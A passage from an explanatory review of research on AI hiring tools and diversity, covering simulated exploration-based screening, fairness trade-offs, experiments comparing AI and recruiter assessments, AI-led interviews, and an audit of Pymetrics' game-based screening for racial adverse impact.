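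The third method divides extra hires by extra interviews, as in Cowgill's experiment, but here the extra interviews occur because some applicants are randomly assigned to lenient screeners. Suppose strict screeners interview 40 of 1,000 applicants and the firm hires 5, while lenient screeners interview 60 of 1,000 and the firm hires 7. The 20 extra interviews produce 2 extra hires, a yield of 10%. The extra interviewees are borderline applicants whom a strict screener would have rejected.

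Li and colleagues calculated this yield separately for borderline applicants in the upper and lower halves of each model's scores.

| Borderline interviewees | Hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| High supervised-learning score | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low supervised-learning score | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| High exploration score | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Low exploration score | 6.3% | 6.9% |

The pattern matches the main results, but most of it could be chance. The differences in hiring and the higher Black and Hispanic share among high exploration scorers are each about as large as their standard errors. Only the sharp fall in the Black and Hispanic share among high supervised-learning scorers is clearly larger than chance would produce. This method gives good evidence that supervised learning reduced diversity, but only weak evidence that exploration improved both diversity and hiring.

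### Removing race and gender from the model

Li and colleagues also ran the exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender. The share of its picks who were Black or Hispanic fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4% and close to these groups' share of applicants. The estimated yield fell slightly but stayed well above the recruiters'.

The White and Asian shares changed more. Asian applicants rose from 43% of picks to 63%, and White applicants fell from 33% to 23%. When the model could use ethnicity, being Asian lowered an applicant's bonus because most applicants were Asian. Without that input, many Asian applicants looked unusual because of their education and work history. The blinded model also gave attending a top university the same weight for Asian applicants as for others, whereas the original model gave it less.

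The comparison shows that a model's uncertainty about applicants does not necessarily depend on their group. If most applicants with unusual careers belong to the majority, a blinded exploring model could give majority applicants most of the extra interviews. An employer would have to run the model on its own applicants to know which groups it would favour.

### How much the simulation can show

The firm never used either model to choose interviewees, so the researchers could update a model only with results for applicants whom both it and a recruiter had picked. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre majors when recruiters interviewed only five. In live use, the model would learn from all 50, and its uncertainty about theatre majors would drop quickly. In the simulation it learns from five, so theatre majors keep a large bonus for longer. The 24.3% figure may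 therefore overstate how many Black and Hispanic applicants a live system would go on selecting.

Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned much over the 16 months. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the exploring model's selections did not decline. This may be because they did well in interviews, or just because there were too few results to change the model's predictions. Exploration also produced no measurable gain in yield. The supervised model's estimated yield was higher overall, though the two were almost identical by the end, and the differences were not statistically significant.

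To see how further learning might change the models' selections, the researchers simulated outcomes for every applicant. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily through 2018 to 100%. The exploring model selected more Black applicants, at first because of their bonus and later because its predictions had improved. The supervised model's predictions also improved, but much more slowly, because it had initially selected so few Black applicants. When the researchers instead made a minority group's prospects fall, the exploring model sharply cut the number it selected. Exploration therefore gives a group a chance to show results without guaranteeing it a share of interviews.

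The models also predicted hiring rather than performance, so any bias in the firm's interviews would affect both their picks and their yields. Li and colleagues had mid-year ratings for only 180 of the people hired and promotion records for 233. The hires recruiters were most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating. Higher exploration scores were associated with more promotions but not clearly with ratings. These results give no sign that using the models would lower job performance, but they come from a small and possibly unrepresentative group of employees.

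### Why supervised learning reduced diversity here

In Li and colleagues' simulation, supervised learning cut interviews of Black and Hispanic applicants at this firm by more than half, whereas the model in Cowgill's experiment increased the hiring of non-traditional candidates. One reason for the difference is that Cowgill's model could only add interviews, while the simulated models replaced the recruiters and allocated a fixed number of interviews.

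The groups differed too, because Cowgill's category of non-traditional candidates was much broader than race. Supervised learning also helped one underrepresented group at the Fortune 500 firm, raising women's share of interviews from 34% to 41%.

The firm's own hiring record probably explains much of the racial result. Black and Hispanic applicants were 9.4% of interviewees in 2018 and 2019 but less than 5% of hires over the whole period. If their share of interviewees was similar in other years, the firm hired them at roughly half the rate of other interviewees, or less. A model trained to predict hiring, with race among its inputs, would probably score them lower, whereas Cowgill's model had no demographic inputs.

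It is harder to tell why so few of these interviewees were hired. Declined offers alone do not explain it, because a supervised model trained to predict offers selected even fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, under 2%. The interviewers may have been biased, or recruiters may have screened these applicants less strictly, which would have made those they interviewed weaker on average. Rambachan and Roth's theory implies that the model should have favoured these applicants if recruiters had screened them more strictly and the interviews had been fair.

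This firm also had far less data than Cowgill's. It had hired roughly 290 people in the training period, of whom perhaps 15 or fewer were Black or Hispanic. A model can learn very little from so few hires about which Black and Hispanic applicants are likely to do well. Exploration should be most useful when examples are this scarce.

### Requiring equal selection rates

An employer can also raise diversity directly by requiring the model to select groups at equal rates. Li and colleagues tested a supervised model whose picks had to match the mix of applicants in each batch of 100. Its estimated yield was about 10%, no better than the recruiters' and far below the unconstrained model's 32%. They attribute the loss to having to meet the requirement in every batch. The firm interviewed only five or six people per batch, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time,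 whether the batch contained several strong ones or none.

Timing does not obviously explain such a large loss. About 19% of the constrained model's picks were Black or Hispanic. If the firm had hired none of them and 32% of the others, the yield would still have been about 26%. The constraint also fixed the balance between White and Asian applicants in every batch, which would have displaced more of the applicants the model preferred. Even so, the result is better evidence against this rigid quota than against equal selection rates in general. An employer that applied the same requirement over several months could choose the strongest applicants from each group more freely.

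Each group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would do the job well, mainly determines how much equal selection rates lower the quality of those selected. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 interviews, and a model correctly identifies everyone who is suited. If 40 in each group are suited, it can select 30 from each without selecting anyone unsuited. If 40 are suited in group A and 20 in group B, a model without an equal-rate requirement selects those 60, and the impact ratio for group B is 0.5. Equal selection rates would require 30 from each group, so ten unsuited people from group B would replace ten suited people from group A.

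When a model's scores are higher on average for one group, equal selection rates usually require a lower cut-off for the other group. Two applicants who differ only in group membership can then get different results, so removing one kind of bias (unequal selection rates) introduces another (unequal treatment).

Unequal base rates also bring other fairness criteria into conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). One is calibration, which means that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of success in every group. The other is balance, which means that the average score of suited applicants is the same in every group, as is the average score of unsuited applicants.

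Let μ be a group's base rate, y the average score of its suited applicants and x the average score of its unsuited ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate:

μy + (1 − μ)x = μ

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Suppose the base rates are 0.4 and 0.2, and unsuited applicants score 0.1 on average in each group. The equation then gives suited applicants an average of 0.85 in the first group but only 0.60 in the second, even though every score is an accurate estimate. A developer can satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, which means that x is 0 and y is 1.

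Employers rarely know the true share of suited applicants in each group. If interviewers wrongly fail half the suited applicants in group B, a true share of 40% appears in the records as 20%. Equal selection rates would then seem to reduce accuracy, although they would not if the model could identify the suited applicants correctly.

Komiyama and Noda note that if groups are equally skilled, a rule that keeps learning will eventually select them at nearly equal rates without any constraint. Exploration can therefore help an employer find out whether a gap between groups in its records is due to a lack of data. It cannot correct biased interviews, because the algorithm would learn from the same interviewers' verdicts.

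## Experiments with software and recruiters judging the same applicants

Li and colleagues had to estimate how many of the applicants their models picked would have done, because the firm had never interviewed them. An experiment can avoid this problem by having software and people assess the same applicants. It can also show how applicants react when they learn who or what will assess them. If some withdraw, the employer can shortlist only from those who remain.

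### Who stays in the process

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 applicants to an online interview, in which they typed answers to five questions. In the invitation, the researchers told a random group of applicants that AI would evaluate their answers and told the rest that a hiring team would. The interview was otherwise the same for both groups.

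Among applicants who expected a hiring team to assess them, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. Among those who expected AI to assess them, 69% of women and 48% of men did. Women therefore made up 29% of completed applications with AI and 22% without it, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The published figures imply that only about 50 women were in the AI group, so the size of the effect on women is quite uncertain.

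The researchers also surveyed 129 technology workers. Of the women, 71% expected a hiring team to be biased against women, and 59% expected the same of AI. Avery and colleagues suggest that women completed more applications because they expected less bias from AI. This doesn't explain why fewer men completed them, since the men surveyed did not expect AI to be more biased than people.

A larger experiment did not reproduce the effect. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators over two months from April 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They invited 2,535 of the applicants to record answers to preset questions, and told about half that AI would assess the recordings. Telling them this lowered completion by about one percentage point among women and three among men. The two-point difference has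 a margin of error of about eight points either way, so it is far below the roughly 30-point difference in the earlier experiment. The later applicants had to record themselves speaking instead of typing, and they probably had more experience with AI. Either could explain the different result, but the claim that AI assessment attracts women is now supported by only one fairly small experiment.

Whether applicants continued depended much more on the format of the interview than on who would assess it. The researchers compared asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record their answers alone, with a live interview on Zoom, to which they invited 94 applicants, and with a control group of 667 who only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested. In the control group, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those invited to an asynchronous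 one. The asynchronous rate was 28 points below the live rate and 45 points below the control group's, though the larger gap includes the burden of doing any interview at all. Asking for video instead of audio alone lowered the rate by a further six points.

Strong applicants withdrew at least as often as others, which matters because an employer might welcome withdrawals that came mainly from weak or uninterested applicants. Among the tenth with the most experience, 89% continued in the control group and 36% completed an asynchronous interview. Among the tenth with the highest résumé scores, the figures were 92% and 44%.

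In the control group, women were about as likely as men to continue, but they were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete an asynchronous interview. As a result, men's share of the remaining pool was about five points higher than in the control group, a difference not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race.

To find out why people withdrew, the researchers asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine receiving one of the two interview invitations. Those who imagined an asynchronous interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. The two groups had similar beliefs about pay and the effort involved. An employer might therefore lose fewer applicants if it invited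 fewer people to record an interview and told them it had been selective.

### Showing evaluators the software's scores

In the second part of their 2024 study, Avery and colleagues asked 507 people who worked in technology to rate the web developer applicants. About 84% of these evaluators had been involved in hiring. Each rated two men and two women on a scale from 0 to 100, using the applicants' interview answers and a short profile, and knew that the ratings would help decide who moved on. About a third of the evaluators, chosen at random, saw the applicant's first name and the AI's score. The others saw either the name without the score or neither.

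| What evaluators saw | Average rating, men minus women |
|---|---|
| Name, no AI score | 2.9 points |
| Name and AI score | 1.1 points |
| No name, no AI score | about 0.2 points |

Only the first gap is statistically significant. It was wider among the highest ratings, where men were about eight percentage points more likely than women to reach the top tenth. Because the gap almost disappeared when the evaluators did not see names, it probably reflects unequal treatment of equivalent applicants. The AI had scored women slightly higher than men on average (32 versus 30), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

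The evidence that the AI's scores narrowed the gap is weaker than it looks in the table. When the researchers directly compared the gap with and without the scores, the change was significant only at the 90th percentile of the ratings, where it was 6.6 points. The changes at the average, the median and the 75th percentile could have been due to chance.

The AI's scores appeared to make the most difference to evaluators who believed men were better at web development. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points below men without the scores and 0.6 points below with them. Evaluators without this belief showed no significant gap in either case. This fits the idea that better information can correct a mistaken belief about a group, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

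The researchers then combined the two halves of the study to simulate the whole process. Using AI for both the invitation and the ratings raised women's share of applicants at the median rating by 8.6 points, almost entirely because more women completed the interview. At the 90th percentile, where the evaluators' ratings mattered more, it raised women's share by 7.7 points, or 160%. That implies a rise from about 5% to between 12% and 13%, still well below women's 29% share of completed applications.

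These estimates are less certain than their very small p-values make them look. The researchers built each simulated pool of 10,000 by drawing repeatedly from 289 real applicants, fewer than 100 of them women. Repeated draws add no information about those women. The result at the median also depends on the rise in women's completion rate, which the 2026 experiment did not reproduce.

### How biased the software would have to be

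Avery and colleagues also asked how much bias against women would cancel the gain. They first estimated how evaluators' ratings depended on the AI's score. They then cut every woman's AI score by a share b and predicted her new rating:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × AI score × (1 − b) + β₂ × H + other facts about her

H is the average rating she received from evaluators who saw her name but not her AI score, and β₁ measures how much ratings follow the AI. Men's scores stayed the same.

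When women's AI scores were cut by 10%, women still did better than in a process without AI. With a 25% cut they did worse, but only at the very top of the ratings. Even with a 100% cut, which gives every woman an AI score of zero, women's share at the median remained higher than without AI, because so many more of them had completed the interview.

In this calculation, the bias lowers women's ratings by less than their scores because the evaluators followed the scores only in part. Suppose β₁ is 0.5 and a woman's AI score is 32. A 25% cut lowers her score by 8 points but her rating by only 4. If the employer used the AI's score alone to choose its shortlist, she would lose all 8 points. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to how much bias an employer could tolerate in software that rejects applicants automatically. It also assumes that evaluators would trust a biased tool as much as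 an unbiased one, and that women would keep applying at the higher rate.

### A thousand interviews scored twice

In the 2026 experiment, Avery and colleagues analysed 1,019 applicants who had completed an asynchronous interview. Four experienced recruiters from an international recruitment firm scored the interviews on communication and other skills, such as problem-solving and composure, with at least one recruiter, chosen at random, assessing each applicant. A commercial software tool scored the same interviews on the same criteria.

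The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool received only transcripts, without the applicant's résumé, sex or ethnicity. The tool turns each answer into numbers using a language model and a simpler method that records which words appear, and a regression model then turns those numbers into scores. The vendor trained the tool on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. It therefore learned from human judgements, which may contain a bias that the raters share.

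The researchers ran the study with the interview platform that supplied the tool. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform at the time. It produced the scores independently of the researchers. The Australian Research Council funded the work.

The tool and the recruiters produced very different shortlists. The last column below covers applicants classed in the study as underrepresented minorities, who are mainly Black and Hispanic.

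| Group | Men | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| Tool's top quarter | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Tool's top tenth | 42.2% | 42.0% |

The table omits the recruiters' top tenth because recruiters gave so many people the same high marks that the top tenth was essentially the same group as the top quarter. A separate commercial tool ranked the résumés of everyone who had applied, including those who never did an interview. Men made up 55.7% of its top quarter, almost exactly their share of all applicants.

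The withdrawals had a small effect compared with the difference between the shortlists. Women were about 44% of applicants and 41% of those who completed an interview. They made up 37% of the recruiters' top quarter and 52% of the tool's, so even after the withdrawals, the tool's shortlist had a higher share of women than the applicant pool.

### Predicting who finds a new job

To check whether a more diverse shortlist was also a worse one, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. The next table shows how many percentage points more likely an applicant was to have each outcome if their score was one standard deviation higher.

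| Outcome | Tool's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Employed, if unemployed when applying | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

When the researchers used both scores together to predict who would find a new job or role, the tool's effect was 6.8 points and the recruiters' was 0.9, so the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the tool's. This is fairly good evidence that the tool was more accurate, but the difference between the two is significant only at the 10% level for the first two outcomes. The difference is clearer for seniority, but the researchers had not chosen that outcome in advance, much of a person's seniority predates the interview, and the tool's advantage there shrinks after adjustment for experience and other characteristics.

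The tool's scores accounted for only 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores for only 0.6%. Employers hire programmers partly for technical skills, which these interviews did not test.

Finding a new job is an imperfect measure of ability because it depends on other employers' decisions. If those employers discriminate against a group, its strongest members will look weaker than they are. Some of those employers may also have used the same platform. High ratings would then have partly helped people find work, making the tool look more accurate than it is.

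The measure also depends on how hard people look for work. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* that 21% of applicants who failed an AI interview reported a new job five months later, compared with 16% of those who never completed the interview. They attribute the difference to motivation. An applicant who gives careful answers in one interview may also apply for more jobs, so the tool may have measured effort as well as ability.

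### Time of day, first impressions and bunched scores

Avery and colleagues looked for weaknesses in human judgement that might explain why the recruiters predicted less well. They first ran a small noise audit, in which all four recruiters scored the same 100 interviews. The recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66, which is between the earlier figures for interviewers on the same panel and for interviewers who met the applicant separately. Recordings remove one source of disagreement, since every recruiter hears the same answers.

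The experiment also adds to the thin evidence on occasion noise. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days in random order, so the applicants they assessed in the evening should have been no better than those they assessed in the morning. Yet recruiters gave lower scores in the late morning and higher ones around midday and again in the evening. The tool's scores for the same interviews showed no such pattern when sorted by the time the recruiter scored them, which suggests that applicant quality did not vary over the day. Recruiters' scores also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on.

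The researchers next tested for anchoring, in which a first impression influences later judgements. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated with their scores for each later answer at above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. Adding the last four answers improved the tool's predictions of who would find a new job but barely improved the recruiters'.

However, the first answer may not have been the cause. Recruiters' scores for the later answers were at least as closely related to one another as to the score for the first. This would also happen if recruiters formed a general impression of the applicant and applied it to every answer. Everyone answered the questions in a similar order, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. An employer could reduce either problem by having a different recruiter score each answer.

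Recruiters also bunched their ratings, giving nearly half of their scores between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. The tool's scores were spread more widely, in roughly a bell curve. Bunching loses information, since an employer with ten interview slots cannot use the scores to choose among 50 applicants who all received the same one. Recruiters who used more of the scale seemed to predict better, but the comparison included only four recruiters, so it is weak evidence.

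These weaknesses could explain why the recruiters were less accurate, but not why they ranked men higher. Afternoon tiredness or a reluctance to give extreme scores would affect men and women alike unless it also made recruiters rely more on stereotypes, which the researchers did not test. As in the earlier examples, random errors would tend to weaken the effect of a preference for men.

### Whether the more diverse shortlist is less biased

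On average, the tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored men 0.11 above women, a gap that narrowly misses significance. The tool also scored underrepresented minorities 0.19 standard deviations above other applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 below. Because the tool's gaps were larger than the recruiters', these averages don't establish that the recruiters' shortlist was biased and the tool's corrected it.

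If bias means unequal selection rates, the tool's shortlist was more biased by sex than the recruiters'. The figures imply that women's impact ratio in the recruiters' top quarter was 0.84, which meets the four-fifths benchmark. Men's impact ratio fell below the benchmark in the tool's rankings, at 0.65 in the top quarter and 0.51 in the top tenth. An employer that used the tool as its only screen could therefore face an adverse impact claim from men, even if the tool narrowed the employer's diversity gap.

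Unequal selection rates would be justified if the women had given better interviews. The tool's gap in favour of women fell from 0.19 to 0.10 points on the five-point scale when the researchers adjusted for differences in applicants' other characteristics.

We can't tell from the career outcomes whether the rest of the gap was deserved. A gap of 0.25 standard deviations in the tool's scores corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 percentage points in the chance of finding a new job (0.25 × 7.2). Among applicants with similar résumé scores, men and women found new jobs at almost the same rate, but the margin of error is about four points either way, so the true difference could match the tool's ranking or the recruiters'. Even a precise estimate wouldn't answer the question if other employers treated men and women unequally.

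The researchers also found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity in how well the tool's scores predicted new jobs. But the test was not very sensitive, because the estimated link between scores and new jobs was about half as strong for underrepresented minorities as for other applicants, and even that difference could have been due to chance.

The 2024 study tested for bias in the sense of unequal treatment by hiding names from some evaluators. In the 2026 experiment, recruiters could see or hear the applicants, while the tool scored transcripts. The recruiters may have reacted to a woman's voice or an accent, or noticed something relevant in how applicants spoke that a transcript leaves out. Having recruiters score the transcripts too would help separate these explanations. The tool may also treat people unequally, since word choice can be a proxy for sex or ethnicity.

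The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this tool would have produced a more diverse shortlist than these four recruiters, and reasonable evidence that it would have been at least as accurate. It doesn't establish which shortlist was closer to the one an unbiased judge would have chosen.

### When software conducts the interview

The tools in these experiments scored answers to fixed questions, while newer systems hold a conversation with the applicant and leave the assessment to recruiters. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel tested one of these newer systems in an experiment with about 70,000 applicants. All the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

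The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI voice agent, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Recruiters then evaluated every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research in this area, reports that 53,660 applicants were assigned an interviewer rather than given the choice.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, according to a 2025 abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The abstract also reports increases of 18% in job starts and 17% in the number of people still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In the newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the people hired were no less productive.

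Their explanation is that human interviews are noisy. Interviewers differ in what they ask and how they follow up, so recruiters receive different information about equivalent applicants. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews were more consistent and yielded more information relevant to hiring, though the AI still responded to what each applicant said. This fits the older finding that standard questions improve agreement between interviewers. However, the main results combine all applicants, so they show better hiring but not whether any group's share changed.

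PSG Global Solutions, the recruitment firm that took part, owns the AI interviewer and so had an interest in the result, although random assignment protects the comparison from the most obvious distortions. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that PSG now uses trials like this one to deploy its AI.

Applicants seemed less put off than in the experiment with recorded interviews. Nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, perhaps because it was more convenient. They were choosing between two interviews, though, so this does not show how many would have continued if the firm had required no interview. Technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones.

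Aka and colleagues tested what recruiters gain from an AI interview when they would otherwise have only a résumé. The AI questions applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. The paper is a revised version of *Better Together*. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the AI interviewer.

In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who saw only the résumé and its keyword score. A hiring manager, who did not know which recruiter had chosen whom, then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be small or very large.

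A second experiment added the interview to the hiring process for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. The final interview pass rate was 54% with AI and 34% without it, but each figure is based on only 35 candidates, so the gap could be due to chance.

The report seems to help by checking what résumés claim. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent software developer reviewed 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of 180 skill judgements. Men and women overstated their skills at similar rates.

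The gains were largest for people with short work histories. In the company's past data, Aka and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI's report raised that rate from 62% to 79% for junior candidates and from 78% to 86% for others. In the second experiment, the one-third of applicants who gained most from being ranked by AI score instead of résumé score averaged 2.7 years of experience, while the one-third who lost most averaged 5.6 years.

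Many applicants withdrew in the second experiment, as in the one with recorded interviews. Three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview did not complete it, and women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. If half of those invited had been women, women would have made up about 48.5% of those who completed the interview.

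## What one vendor's tools did to four million applications

Each of these experiments covered only a few jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined software that many employers used routinely. Pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, gave the researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that did not let it edit or veto their findings. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenue above $5 billion. They show whom the software recommended, but not whom the employers interviewed or hired.

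### How game play becomes a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and planning ability. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith's (2026) interview with the researchers, describes a balloon-popping game meant to measure tolerance for risk. Nobody wins or loses the games, and the software records features of how each person plays.

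*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Pymetrics builds a model for a particular role. The employer first chooses 50 to 100 high-performing employees in the role, who play the same games as applicants. Pymetrics then fits a model that distinguishes their play from that of a sample of past players. An applicant's score therefore measures how closely their play resembles that of the chosen employees. The past players serve as counterexamples whether or not they could do the job.

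Scores run from 0 to 1, and the software recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Some employers divide the scores into finer tiers, but Bommasani and colleagues treat everyone below 0.5 as rejected. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at people the software had not recommended.

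Pymetrics tried to remove bias before it released a model. It withheld race and sex from the model, then tested the model on past players who had reported their race and sex, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each group. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, the company's data scientists looked for a different combination of game features that would pass. If they found none that was also accurate enough, they did not release a model. Houser had this kind of correction in mind when she argued that people can find and reduce the bias in software.

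### What the earlier audit covered

Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, but the audit team kept control of the methods and results.

The auditors read the code from seven client projects. They confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs and that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They also tried to get a biased model through the test by feeding in distorted data about an employer's staff, but failed. A careless data scientist could still have skipped the test, but a second data scientist had to review every model before its release.

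This was good evidence that Pymetrics followed its stated process before releasing a model, but weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the test group. Suppose a model passes 50% of White players and 45% of Black players in the test group, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If 60% of the White applicants for a job pass, and the rate for Black applicants stays at 45%, the ratio falls to 0.75 without any error in the code.

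Pymetrics said it rechecked its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not examine those checks. They had also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex, and they did not investigate whether the games predict job performance.

### How pooling hid the gaps

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths benchmark. Earlier research by Pymetrics staff had also pooled results across employers and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

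But an applicant applies for a particular job, and the US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. An invented example shows how much the pooled figure can hide:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 72 of 200 (36%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 552 of 1,000 (55.2%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.92 |

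The large gap in finance almost disappears in the pooled data because most people applied to the warehouse. Pooling can even reverse a gap. Suppose the warehouse recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance firm recommends 40% and 30%, a Black-to-White ratio of 0.75 at both. If 80% of Black applicants but only 20% of White applicants apply to the warehouse, the pooled rates are 54% for Black and 48% for White applicants.

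Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, and judged statistical significance by

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is their combined selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the finance job, p is 0.48 and z is 4.8.

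When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will be flagged by chance. Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The correction reduced the number flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82.

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
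|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The totals differ because the researchers left out positions with too few applicants of known race. The last column counts applications rather than people, and it is larger than the one before it for Black and Asian applicants because flagged positions received more of their applications, on average, than other positions did. 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact against their group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but these are shares of applications.

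If the software had recommended Black applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have passed, a difference of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the difference was 25 points, or 29,320 applications. Closing the gap for Black applicants in those 82 positions alone would have raised their overall selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for White applicants.

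The test could exaggerate the problem because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best of several groups is often partly lucky. But such luck should have produced about as many flagged positions for Hispanic applicants as for Black applicants, since they applied in similar numbers. Only six positions were flagged for Hispanic applicants, so luck probably explains little of the result.

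Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the benchmark, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. The software had little effect on the balance between men and women. It had an adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%.

The figures are higher for some combinations of race and sex, which the earlier audit had left out. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and Black men sent 35% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Black men. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most selected group.

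### What the gaps say about bias

The study measures bias as unequal selection rates. Any given model treats applicants equally in that two people who play the games identically get the same score, whatever their race. The study cannot test for unequal prediction errors, because the researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job.

The cause of the gaps is also uncertain. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith she guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She cited a friend's observation that avoiding risk means something different to a person at the poverty line than to one who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees on whom Pymetrics trained its models were not very diverse. If those employees were mostly White, and White players tend to take more risks with the balloons, a model may reward risk-taking even if it has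 nothing to do with the work. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on those employees.

Missing data make the totals uncertain too. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether Pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications. Some flagged positions had more Black and Asian applicants than the records show, and other positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differed from those who did not. The four-fifths rule applies only in the United States, and many applicants lived elsewhere. London was the most common city in the data.

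The study's most important limitation for the argument about diversity is that no recruiters judged the same applicants. Stanford HAI describes the findings as showing that such tools increase racial bias, but Bana acknowledged to Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. As Autor and Scarborough found at the retailer they studied, a test on which Black applicants score lower does not necessarily reduce their share of hires. Pymetrics' models could have been more or less biased than the screening they replaced.

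The study is strong evidence against one part of Houser's case, because a vendor that tested every model for adverse impact, and passed an outside audit of those tests, still produced large gaps in many positions. The study does not settle whether software is less biased than people. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

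### Being rejected everywhere

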